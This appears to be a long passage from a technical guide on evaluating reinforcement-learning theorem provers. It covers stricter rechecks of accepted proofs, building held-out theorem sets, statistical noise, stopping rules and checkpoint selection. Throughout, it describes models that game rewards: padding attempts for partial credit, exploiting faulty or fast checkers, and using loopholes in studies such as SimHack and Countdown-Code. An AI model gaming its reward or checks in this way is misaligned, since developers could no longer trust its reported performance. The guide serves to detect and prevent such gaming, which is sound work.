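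A time limit distorts the pass rate when it rejects valid proofs. Suppose 30% of attempts are valid proofs and a quarter of those exceed the limit. The logged pass rate is then 22.5%. If the prover learns to write the same proofs in a form that checks faster, the rate climbs to 30%, although the prover has proved no new theorems. If the prover moves on to theorems that need longer proofs, more valid proofs may time out, and the pass rate can look flat while the auxiliary reward rises. A busy server can also lower the rate, so comparing checkpoints requires the same time limit and comparable hardware.

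### A third curve

In practice, it helps to recheck a sample of accepted proofs with a stricter, slower checker and plot the result beside the other two curves. If the pipeline accepts a share p of all attempts, and a share f of the sampled proofs passes the recheck, the third curve is p · f. Rechecking a sample of n proofs gives this curve a standard error of about p · √(f(1 − f)/n).

A small sample is enough to detect a large fault. Of 100 accepted proofs from the faulty LongCat model, about 29 would have passed a recheck, give or take 5. Rechecking 100 proofs every 25 steps adds little work to a run that checks 1,024 attempts at every step. Rare faults need larger samples. If 1% of accepted proofs are invalid, a sample of 100 misses them all 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 misses them all 5% of the time. Rechecking every proof of a theorem that the prover has never solved before may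 catch a new trick sooner, but those proofs should stay out of the random sample.

Some strict checks take little enough compute to run on every attempt. *LLM2Cert* (2026), a system that writes and checks proofs, accepts a proof only if it compiles, leaves a digital fingerprint of the theorem unchanged, and uses no axioms beyond the standard three. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest possible verification in the reward itself. A participant in Rute's discussion gave the same advice, arguing that losing speed is a smaller problem than having to repair a model after training.

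Checkers still have to trade some security for speed. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation of a proof-checking service, explains that the service trusts the Lean environment so that it can handle large volumes. It refers users with untrusted code to slower tools that run proofs in isolation. A developer can use a fast checker for the reward and a tool like comparator for the third curve. The two should differ as much as possible, because the recheck will miss any fault they share. The recheck should also stay out of the reward, or the prover will be trained to pass it.

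The same plot can account for time limits if the developer also reruns a sample of timed-out attempts with a longer limit, applies the strict check to them, and adds the estimated share of valid ones to p · f.

A constant gap between the second and third curves may only reflect a stricter standard, such as a ban on native evaluation. If the gap widens, the prover is probably learning to exploit the faster checker, and the developer should measure the auxiliary reward's divergence from the third curve instead of the second.

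## How should a held-out theorem set be built and read?

The training log records the pass rate on the current training theorems, which change during the run. A held-out theorem set stays fixed and never enters training, so the developer can compare checkpoints by running each one on it.

### Why the training pass rate drifts

Developers often change the mix of theorems on purpose. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* drops a problem once the model has solved it on every attempt in two consecutive rounds of data collection, and keeps those the model has never solved. This saves computation but lowers the pass rate.

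Suppose a prover always proves 300 of 1,000 theorems, proves another 300 half the time, and never proves the other 400. Its pass rate is 45%. If the trainer drops the first 300, the rate falls to 21%, although the prover has not changed. If the prover then learns to prove the middle group 80% of the time, the logged rate is 34%, which looks like a decline from 45%. On the original 1,000 theorems, the rate would have risen to 54%.

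The mix of training problems can also get easier. *Goedel-Code-Prover* adds the lemmas from its decompositions to the training pool, and these lemmas are usually simpler than the theorems they came from.

Repetition causes a different problem, because a prover that sees a theorem for the fifth time may have memorized the proof. *Rewarding the Unlikely* avoids this by going through its 9,600 training theorems only once. With 32 attempts at each theorem, the untrained model proved 7,707 and the model in training proved 7,860. This comparison is fair, but it understates the final model's performance because a barely trained model attempted the early theorems.

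### Gaming and memorization

A prover that memorizes proofs gets better at the training theorems and no better at others. A prover that has learned to pad its attempts can usually pad them on any theorem. Recording the auxiliary reward A and the verdict V on both sets therefore helps to tell the two apart:

| | A in training | V in training | A held out | V held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better at proving | rises | rises | rises | rises |
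| Gaming | rises | flat | rises | flat |
| Memorizing proofs | rises | rises | flat | flat |
| Invalid proofs that pass the check | rises | rises | rises | rises |

The first and last rows look the same, so the held-out proofs also need the stricter recheck described earlier. Mixed cases are also possible. For example, a prover might memorize which openings earned credit on particular theorems. A would then rise only on the training theorems, while V stayed flat on both the training and held-out sets.

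A gap between training and held-out results indicates memorization only if the two sets of theorems are otherwise alike. *Rewarding the Unlikely* sets aside 200 theorems from the same source as its training data, because results on the miniF2F test problems were too erratic. After training, the share proved within 32 attempts had risen from 78.3% to 84.3% on the 200 theorems, but only from 47.1% to 48.8% on miniF2F. The prover had improved on new theorems of the kind it trained on, though the miniF2F result alone might have suggested memorization. A developer needs a held-out sample from the training source to detect memorization, and a separate benchmark to test whether the improvement carries over to other mathematics.

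Altered copies of known problems can also help detect memorization. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) introduces MiniF2F-ALF, a set of 488 statements made by mutating the 244 miniF2F test problems and changing their numbers and variables. A prover that had memorized the originals should do worse on the copies. But a mutation can also make a theorem harder, so a gap between the two scores that widens during training is better evidence of memorization than a gap at one checkpoint.

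### Removing near-duplicates

A held-out theorem is of little use if the training data contains nearly the same one. *Goedel-Code-Prover* describes three checks for overlap between its training problems and 427 benchmark tasks. The first check removed every training problem whose title or description exactly matched a benchmark task.

They then stripped the standard boilerplate from the Lean programs and searched for shared passages. Thirteen tasks shared at least 50 consecutive characters with a training program, three shared at least 100, and none shared 200. Many of the 50-character matches were generic Lean fragments, so a low threshold mostly finds text that any two programs might share.

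Finally, the developers used a language model to turn each program into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and flagged pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1. Two tasks were flagged, one at 0.997. The developers read both pairs and found that the programs or their specifications differed too much for a proof of one to work for the other. An automatic score is therefore a way to choose which pairs to read.

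These audits compared programs, and two different programs can still need the same difficult lemma. A developer can compare theorem statements after standardizing variable names, but that misses a theorem written in another form, such as a ≤ b in place of b − a ≥ 0. Lean can help catch these cases. If an automatic tactic proves the held-out theorem when given the training theorem as a fact, but fails without it, the two are too close.

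If the training set grows during the run, the developer has to keep comparing it with the held-out set. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* repeats the comparison in every round because its model keeps writing new formal statements. Once the run has started, the developer should remove any duplicates from the training set and leave the held-out set unchanged.

None of this removes theorems that the base model saw before reinforcement learning began. Only new problems avoid this contamination. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the training cutoff of every model in the system. The system solved three of the six problems, but with so few, each one changes the score by 17 percentage points.

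### Choosing the difficulty

Theorems that the prover always or never proves do not help compare two checkpoints. If training multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every theorem, a theorem with pass rate p provides information about single-attempt success in proportion to p(1 − p), so one theorem that the prover proves half the time provides as much information as about 25 theorems that it proves 1% of the time.

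A developer can't tell from the average pass rate whether a set has enough theorems that the prover proves only some of the time. A prover can score 50% by proving every theorem half the time, or by always proving half of the theorems and never the rest. The developer therefore has to estimate each theorem's pass rate from a separate batch of attempts.

The set also needs harder theorems, such as those the starting model proves one time in twenty or one time in a hundred, because these will become informative as the prover improves. A few easy theorems help show whether the prover has lost an ability it had, but a set made up only of easy theorems would be misleading. The model that Tan and colleagues trained on a judge's score could still solve easy problems after its accuracy on competition problems had collapsed.

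### Correct statements and fixed settings

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 miniF2F problems against the original wording and corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as written. Others were much easier than the originals, for example because the Lean version added an assumption.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists typical causes of such errors, including missing brackets, missing assumptions, and subtraction of natural numbers. In Lean, this subtraction never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

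Some of these errors are more serious than others for comparing checkpoints. An unprovable theorem wastes attempts and lowers the maximum possible pass rate. An oversimplified theorem is still a real theorem, only easier than its name suggests. A statement with contradictory assumptions is the worst case, because the prover may find the contradiction halfway through the run, and the pass rate will then jump.

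The developer should correct the theorems before the first checkpoint, because correcting a theorem changes what is being tested. Ospanov and colleagues tested a pair of models that together translate a problem into Lean and then prove it. The pair scored 77.5% on the original test problems and 65.6% on a corrected version that also restores the competition format, including multiple-choice answers.

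The method of sampling can matter even more than the statements. These are the results of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* on PutnamBench, with the same model throughout:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 4.9% |
| Whole proofs, with feedback from Lean | 32 | 10.4% |
| Splitting into lemmas, with feedback | 32 | 28.9% |
| The same, with tree search | 118 | 41.5% |

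A developer who changes the evaluation method between checkpoints could mistake the effect for learning. Changing the version of Lean or its library can also distort the comparison, since an update can rename a lemma and break a proof that used to pass. A fixed number of attempts, each with a maximum length, is easier to reproduce than a time budget like the 30 minutes per problem in *Goedel-Code-Prover*.

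### Which benchmarks still have room

miniF2F no longer separates the strongest systems. The system built by Chung and colleagues solved 242 of the 244 test problems in one run per problem, where a run includes up to eight rounds of revision. With extra runs and a proof in ordinary language as a guide, it solved the other two. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, conclude that the benchmark has little headroom when systems have large budgets.

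PutnamBench has since reached the same point. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the company's system had solved all 672 problems by August 25, 2026, for an average of about $74 each. The system also found errors in 28 of the statements, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted its corrections, so older scores were measured on a slightly different set of problems.

A developer training a small prover is in a different position. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* gives results for five provers with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at 32 attempts per problem:

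| Benchmark | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (test half) | 68.4% | 84.6% |
| ProverBench | 37.8% | 49.5% |
| ProofNet (test part) | 11.8% | 23.7% |
| PutnamBench | 1.4% | 4.8% |

Many of these figures come from the provers' own developers, so small differences between them mean little. Two of the five provers have no PutnamBench result. For provers of this size, ProverBench scores have the most room to rise or fall. PutnamBench is nearly out of reach, and using a much larger model does not alone change that. *Beyond the Library* (2026) lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, at 7.0% even with 1,024 attempts per problem.

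Harder sets suit stronger provers. FATE covers algebra at three levels. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that popular open provers solved about 50% of the first level, 3% of the second and none of the third. The lean-eval benchmark on Lean's website collects difficult theorems, which mostly have known proofs in ordinary language. They were chosen so that public models would be unable to prove most of them at launch. The leading entry on the Lean leaderboard has solved 264 problems. New problems are still being added, so a developer should use one release for the whole run.

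### Recording both rewards on the same theorems

The auxiliary reward and the pass rate both depend on the mix of theorems. In the earlier example, suppose the average of A is 0.9 on the theorems the prover always proves, 0.7 on those it proves half the time and 0.5 on those it never proves. Dropping the theorems it always proves lowers the average of A from 0.68 to 0.59 and the pass rate from 0.45 to 0.21. The gap between the curves widens from 0.23 to 0.37, even though the prover hasn't changed.

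The developer should score every held-out attempt with both the auxiliary reward and Lean, and compute the divergence from those attempts. If the reward comes from a learned judge that the developer retrains during the run, a frozen copy should score the held-out attempts, or the reward scale will shift between checkpoints.

Some benchmarks allow a more direct test of partial progress. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes TheoremBench, which pairs main theorems with supporting theorems that lead up to them. If the auxiliary reward rises because the prover is getting better at parts of proofs, the prover should also prove more of the supporting theorems, and Lean can check those proofs in full.

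### How much of a change is noise?

With one attempt at each of 244 theorems and a pass rate of 60%, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 244) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs from about 54% to 66%. Smaller sets are much worse. *Beyond the Library* tested its system on 32 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems and solved all of them, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for extreme percentages, still extends down to about 89%.

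Now suppose a later checkpoint proves 20 theorems that the earlier one failed and fails 12 that the earlier one proved. The net gain is 8 theorems, or 3.3 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated samples gives a standard error of 4.4 points for the difference. But the checkpoints attempted the same theorems, and the 212 theorems with unchanged results contribute no noise. The paired test uses only the theorems that switched:

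z = (20 − 12) / √(20 + 12) ≈ 1.4

This z is higher than the unpaired value of 0.7 but below the usual threshold of 1.96. If both checkpoints were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. If the later checkpoint had gained 9 theorems and lost 1, the rise would still have been 3.3 points, but z would have been 2.5. The developer should therefore report gains and losses separately. To detect a rise of this size 80% of the time, with the same share of theorems switching as in the original split, the set would need about 950 theorems.

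Making more attempts at each theorem is the other option. Suppose the prover proves 40% of the theorems 95% of the time, another 40% half the time, and the remaining 20% one time in ten. The average is again 60%. The last column gives the standard error of the change between two checkpoints if no theorem's true pass rate has changed:

| Attempts per theorem | Standard error of the pass rate | Standard error of the change |
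|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 4 | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 16 | 2.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 64 | 2.1 points | 0.4 points |

The middle column levels off at the error from the choice of theorems. That error cancels in the paired comparison, so with 16 attempts per theorem, a rise of 3.3 points is about four standard errors.

That would be strong evidence of improvement on these 244 theorems, but weaker evidence about theorems in general, because training may help on some and hurt on others. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 15 points across theorems, the standard error with 16 attempts per theorem rises from 0.8 points to about 1.3. Only adding theorems can reduce this extra error. More attempts or theorems would not show whether a second training run would give the same result.

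Published error bars often cover only part of the uncertainty in a score. *Rewarding the Unlikely* reports 48.8% ± 0.7 on miniF2F after training. The 0.7 measures only how much the score varies between groups of 32 attempts at the same theorems.

### Single-attempt success and success in many attempts

Training can raise pass@1, the expected share of theorems proved with a single attempt, while lowering pass@k for larger k. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, ordinary GRPO substantially improved held-out pass@k for k from 1 to 16, but with several hundred attempts the trained model did worse than the model it started from.

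Pass@1 and pass@32 are most sensitive to different theorems. If each attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability p, then pass@k for that theorem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Raising p by a fifth, from 50% to 60%, adds 10 points to pass@1 and almost nothing to pass@32, which was already near 100%. If the prover succeeds only once in 32 attempts, the same relative improvement adds 0.6 points to pass@1 and 6.8 points to pass@32. For a given relative improvement, pass@k rises most for theorems with p near 1/k.

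GRPO tended to produce little improvement on exactly those theorems. The experimenters ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by how likely the starting model was to write them, then checked which had become more likely after training. Training usually raised the probability of the common proofs but almost never that of the rarest, an effect they call rank bias. A theorem whose only correct proofs are rare therefore benefits little, and the model can get worse at proving it as it relies more on the approaches it already uses most.

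In this invented example, half the theorems are easy and half are hard. Training raises the chance of proving an easy one from 50% to 80% and lowers the chance for a hard one from 2% to 0.2%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 26% | 40% |
| pass@4 | 51% | 50% |
| pass@32 | 74% | 53% |
| pass@128 | 96% | 61% |

Pass@1 is the right curve for measuring divergence because it averages V over attempts, just as the auxiliary curve averages A. To judge how useful the finished prover will be, the developer should track pass@k with k set to the number of attempts users will make. Setting k to the GRPO group size instead estimates how many theorems of this kind would give the prover at least one success to learn from.

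One batch of attempts is enough for all of these. If c of n attempts at a theorem succeed, an unbiased estimate of its pass@k, for any k up to n, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, the estimate of pass@32 is 75%. Putting the observed rate of 2/64 into the earlier formula would give 64%, which is too low on average.

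Sixteen attempts at each of 244 theorems is 3,904 attempts, about as many as in four training steps of the run by Milikic and colleagues. A developer could run this evaluation about every 25 steps and reserve 64 or more attempts per theorem for a few widely spaced checkpoints.

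## When should training stop, and which checkpoint should be kept?

A developer can use a held-out evaluation every 25 steps or so to decide when to end a run and which checkpoint to keep. These decisions are separate because the last checkpoint is often not the best one, and a developer who has saved every checkpoint can return to an earlier one.

### A stopping rule

Before the run starts, the developer picks a margin, which is the smallest gain that counts as real, and a patience, which is the number of evaluations to wait for such a gain. Then the rule goes as follows:

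1. At fixed intervals, save a checkpoint, run it on the held-out theorems and check its proofs with the strict checker.
2. Compare the verified pass rate with a reference rate, which starts as the untrained model's. If the new rate is higher by more than the margin, it becomes the reference and the waiting count goes back to zero. Otherwise, add one to the count.
3. Stop when the count reaches the patience.
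4. Keep the checkpoint with the highest pass rate.
5. Measure that checkpoint once on theorems that played no part in these decisions.

In the earlier example, which had 16 attempts at each of 244 theorems, the standard error of a change was 0.8 points, so a margin of two standard errors is 1.6 points. The invented series below uses that margin and a patience of four.

| Step | Mean of A | Pass rate | Gain over reference | Waiting count | Shortfall |
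|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 52.0% | – | 0 | – |
| 25 | 0.53 | 54.5% | +2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 57.1% | +2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.58 | 58.0% | +0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 59.6% | +2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 125 | 0.64 | 60.1% | +0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 150 | 0.69 | 59.3% | −0.3 | 2 | 9 |
| 175 | 0.74 | 60.4% | +0.8 | 3 | 12 |
| 200 | 0.79 | 58.8% | −0.8 | 4 | 18 |

Training stops at step 200, and the developer keeps the checkpoint from step 175.

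The reference rate lets small gains add up. Neither step 75 nor step 100 beat the evaluation before it by more than 1.6 points, but together they gained 2.5. However, a prover that gains 0.3 points per evaluation gains only 1.2 in four, so the rule will probably stop it while it is still learning. This margin and patience imply that the developer considers another 100 steps worthwhile only if they bring more than 1.6 points. At the speed of the run by Milikic and colleagues, 100 steps take about 29 hours.

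The choice of step 175 is uncertain because the checkpoints from steps 100 and 125 score within noise of it. The developer can re-evaluate all three with 64 attempts per theorem, which halves the standard error of a comparison to 0.4 points. If they still tie, the checkpoint from step 100 seems safest, since it had the least training after the two curves separated.

If users will make 32 attempts at each theorem, the developer should apply the rule to pass@32, with a margin calculated for that measure.

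### What the auxiliary curve adds

The last column of the table gives the shortfall described earlier, in percentage points. Between steps 0 and 50, the pass rate rose by 5.1 points while A rose by 0.06. If the pass rate had kept rising at the same rate relative to A, it would have been 68% at step 150, but it was 59%.

The shortfall is visible by step 150, two evaluations before the rule stops the run. The warning could come sooner, because the training log contains A for every step.

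But a shortfall alone is a poor reason to stop, since Sun and colleagues' puzzle model would have produced a large one shortly before it mastered its task. A developer who sees a shortfall should let the run continue while testing whether the prover is gaming the reward or just learning slowly, for example by giving its partial proofs to a fixed prover. By the time the waiting count reaches four, the results may show whether to give the run more time.

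The auxiliary curve should not affect which checkpoint is kept. In the example, A is highest at step 200, where the pass rate is lower than at any evaluation since step 75.

### How simple rules perform

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated training curves to test a related rule for a computing platform that runs many training jobs at once. The rule stops a job after k evaluations in a row that are each worse than the one before, and keeps the best checkpoint. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement learning runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while in the rest it kept improving to the end.

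With k = 2, the rule caught 99% of the runs whose scores fell, and 98% of the runs it stopped had falling scores. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the runs whose scores fell, because the loss levelled off at about the same point in good and bad runs. A third rule, which ended reinforcement learning runs at a fixed fraction of their planned length, also stopped 64.5% of the good runs early.

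The effect of k depends on the evaluation interval. At k = 4, the rule in *EvalStop* almost never stopped a run, because the simulator evaluated each run only about six times, mostly before the peak or just after it. The rule saved 24% of the planned computation when runs were evaluated after every 5% of training, compared with 10% at the standard interval of 15% and under 1% at 30%.

A stopping rule based on declines suits a score that rises and then falls. A prover's pass rate may well go flat instead, and the simulation included no flat runs. On a flat curve with independent noise, any three successive scores have a one in six chance of descending, so a rule with k = 2 would soon stop the run by chance. A rule that counts evaluations without a real gain treats flat and falling curves the same way.

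The other option is to let the run finish and choose a checkpoint afterwards. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared this with patience-based stopping in ordinary supervised training, using 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. They measured how far each chosen checkpoint fell short of the best one in the full run. After a full run, choosing by the target metric, such as accuracy, often worked as well as or better than choosing by a validation loss. When the target metric also decided when to stop, the chosen checkpoint sometimes fell further short than it did with a loss.

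One likely reason is that accuracy can stay level for a while as the loss improves, and Apicella and colleagues waited only 20 epochs (passes through the data) for an improvement before stopping, in runs of up to 20,000 epochs on the tabular data. A prover's pass rate can also stay level while the prover gets better at parts of proofs. The pass rate is therefore a better guide to which checkpoint to keep than to when to stop, and a developer who has enough compute to wait much longer for an improvement should do so.

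### Stopping without measuring true reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a stopping point without measuring the true reward during training, using only the proxy reward and a limit on how much the two rewards can differ.

Consider a task with a finite number of situations and actions. The list η records how often the model takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. If R lists the rewards for those actions, the model's expected reward is η · R, the sum of each frequency times its reward. We can treat η as a point and R as a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches the boundary of the possible behaviours, then moves it along that boundary. During this second stage, the true reward can fall while the proxy reward still rises.

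Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, ignoring differences that no behaviour can affect. If a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy, the proxy gains |R| cos φ per unit of distance moved. The true reward's direction could be as much as φ + θ away from the step, and if that exceeds 90 degrees, the step may lower the true reward. This happens when cos φ is less than sin θ, so training should stop at the first step where

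proxy gain / distance moved < sin(θ) · |R|

Training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum possible gain. This threshold is 50% of the maximum if θ is 30 degrees and 17% if θ is 10 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated grids, trees and randomly generated tasks. Without the rule, the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of experiments. With it, the true reward never fell, but stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss, given that the true reward didn't fall in about four experiments in five even without the rule. The rule is so cautious because it protects against a fall in any true reward within the angle, including the worst case.

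The guarantee holds only if θ is an upper limit on the real angle. If the real angle is larger, the outcome can be as bad as never stopping. The proof that this stopping point is best in the worst case also assumes that the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks steadily during training. If it doesn't, the rule may stop at a poor moment, but it still prevents the fall.

A prover developer can't apply the rule directly. A language model's situations are all the texts it might have written so far, and nobody can list how often it acts in each. The most direct way to estimate θ also requires measurements of the true reward, and a developer who has those can watch the pass rate instead. The theory still gives reason to distrust gains that come late and need a large change in behaviour for a small rise in the proxy. Limiting the change in behaviour is another way to avoid them, and Gao and colleagues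 found that a KL penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping did.

### Signals for when trusted checks are scarce

Trusted evaluation in medicine or general conversation may need expensive judges, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to tell when a model has stopped improving.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. During training, their model never sees the criteria that the judge uses to grade its answers. To compute the gap, they put those criteria in the prompt, sample ten answers to each of 300 questions, and measure how probable the model finds those answers with and without the criteria:

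gap = average of (log-probability without criteria − log-probability with criteria)

Both log-probabilities are averages per token. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same thing without the criteria as it would if it were given them.

In all four main runs, the gap and the trusted panel's score peaked within 100 training steps of each other, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. In the runs with a weak judge, the training reward was no help, because it was still at or near its highest when training ended.

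Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated how much of the panel score was lost by stopping at the wrong time, using models of three sizes trained on medical questions with the weak judge. Stopping at the peak of the gap lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while stopping at the peak of the training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. Even the worse method lost little, because the panel score hardly fell after its peak. The stopping point mattered more on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the smallest of the three models peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. They trained only one model for each setting, so the timing could be less reliable elsewhere.

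The second signal is based on unusual answers. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. They measure how far each new answer lies from the cloud of points formed by the starting model's answers. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the cloud's centre, adjusted for how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. They flag an answer if it lies beyond the distance that only 1% of answers like the starting model's would exceed if the cloud is normally distributed. They treat a rising share of flagged answers as a sign of gaming.

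One experiment used this signal to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with two sets of prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the stopped model did better than models trained on a standard reward model without early stopping, with or without a KL penalty.

Either signal would need some adaptation for a prover. A proof has no list of grading criteria, though a proof outline in the prompt might replace the list. Outliers are more of a problem, because a prover that finds a new way to prove theorems will also write proofs unlike the starting model's.

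A prover developer has less need for these signals because Lean checks proofs quickly enough for regular held-out evaluations. They might still be useful where a learned judge replaces most of Lean's checks, or where a single proof takes many minutes to check.

### Why the stopping step does not transfer

The largest collection of repeated runs suggests that it is a bad idea to skip evaluations and stop a run at step 175 just because an earlier run peaked there.

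In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In one version the model could write its own tests, and in the other it could pass by memorizing the examples in the question. They did 325 runs with 33 training recipes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts used the loophole.

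Onset varied widely between training recipes that started from the same model. Sampling more attempts per problem could make it earlier. Presenting easy problems first could also do so, perhaps because the hard problems left for later yielded few correct solutions to reinforce instead of the loophole. Models that used the loophole more often before training did not always reach onset sooner.

Runs of the same recipe varied too. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times, changing only the random seed, and repeatedly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five. The median onset in one group differed from the median in the other by 23.5% on average. For the recipe that left the most loophole-prone problems until last, the average difference was 45%. One recipe with a lower learning rate showed no difference, probably because none of its runs reached onset and all were assigned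 the final step as their onset value. Without that recipe, the average is 27%. Two single runs would usually differ by more than the medians of two groups of five.

They also built a simulator that uses ten runs of the smaller model to estimate how each type of behaviour spreads between problems. It predicted the larger model's median onset with an error of 11.3%, which is more accurate than an estimate from five real runs of the recipe itself. This makes the simulator useful for comparing recipes before training, but it predicts a range of possible onsets, so a developer still has to watch the actual run.

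These models were exploiting a faulty checker. A prover that collects partial credit may behave differently, but its timing is unlikely to be much more regular. Only the interval, margin and patience of a stopping rule can carry over to the next run.

### Late recovery

The main objection to stopping is that true reward can recover. The puzzle model went about 450 steps with almost no complete solutions before its success rate rose sharply. With evaluations every 25 steps, a patience of four evaluations would have ended that run after 100 steps, and it would have taken a patience of more than 18 to reach the recovery. For the prover of Milikic and colleagues, 450 steps would take about five and a half days.

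True reward can also dip before it rises. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a task with a loophole and compares ways to keep a model from using it. One of them, inoculation prompting, tells the model to exploit the loophole during training and leaves that instruction out at test time. It lowered the true reward early in training, but the reward later partly recovered. A strict stopping rule might have ended training during the dip. In theory, best-of-n selection can produce the same pattern, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking.

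No patience setting can rule out a later recovery, but a developer can make stopping reversible by saving the latest model and optimizer state alongside the best checkpoint. If the tests suggest that the prover was making real progress, the developer can resume the run from that saved state.

### The best of ten checkpoints looks better than it is

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 60%, and each measured rate has an independent standard error of 3.1 points, as it would with one attempt at each of 244 theorems. The highest of the ten measurements will be too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, or 4.8 points, so the developer would report 64.8%. Khalaf and colleagues compare this kind of error to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

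The inflation is usually smaller because the checkpoints attempt the same theorems, so an easy set raises all ten scores without favoring any of them. Only chance in the individual attempts contributes to the inflation. In the earlier example, this chance variation has a standard error of 2.4 points with one attempt per theorem, which gives an inflation of 3.7 points. With 16 attempts, the standard error is 0.6 points and the inflation is 0.9. The inflation shrinks further if one checkpoint really is better than the rest.

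Running the winning checkpoint again on the same theorems removes the luck of the attempts, but the checkpoint may still score well because it happens to suit those theorems. Every other decision based on the set, such as when to stop or whether to change the reward, adds a little more bias. The final figure should therefore come from a third set of theorems, which the developer uses once. Apicella and colleagues likewise use one set to choose a checkpoint and another to report its score.

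With 244 theorems and 16 attempts each, the third set has a sampling error of about 2.1 points. If its score is disappointing and the developer picks a different checkpoint in response, the third set has been used for selection, just as the second set was.

### Stopping or repairing

Stopping training keeps the best prover so far but doesn't fix the reward. If the prover was exploiting flaws in the reward, the prover in the next run will probably exploit them too. Stopping also means the current prover can't learn from a better reward.

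Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint and training again from there accomplishes little unless something else changes too. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* resumed from step 80 only after adding a stricter check. The developer should return to a checkpoint from before the prover learned to use the loophole, which may be well before the curves separated. In *Countdown-Code*, the model learned to hack from its supervised training examples. When the experimenters removed every example that used the loophole and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout and the true reward reached about 0.78.

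Repairing the reward is harder, but it can rescue the run. In the same experiments, a fixed penalty for every detected hack let the true reward recover and keep improving. This fix depends on a detector, and a prover may learn to pad its proofs in ways the detector misses.

*What Broke & Why* recommends giving the extra rewards only when the answer is correct, as Ji and colleagues did with accepted proofs. But this removes all partial credit from theorems the prover cannot yet prove, which were the reason for adding an auxiliary reward. It may be better to keep partial credit and make the criteria for it stricter, for example by giving none for restated facts.

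Reducing the auxiliary reward's weight is the easiest change. *What Broke & Why* argues that this only moves the problem elsewhere, because the model can still earn reward without being correct. In standard GRPO, a smaller weight may have little effect, because the weight cancels out for any theorem on which every attempt fails. Cutting the weight to zero does work, and the video-editing model scored best when its process reward faded out partway through training. A prover developer could do the same when the shortfall appears, if enough theorems already have some successful attempts to learn from.
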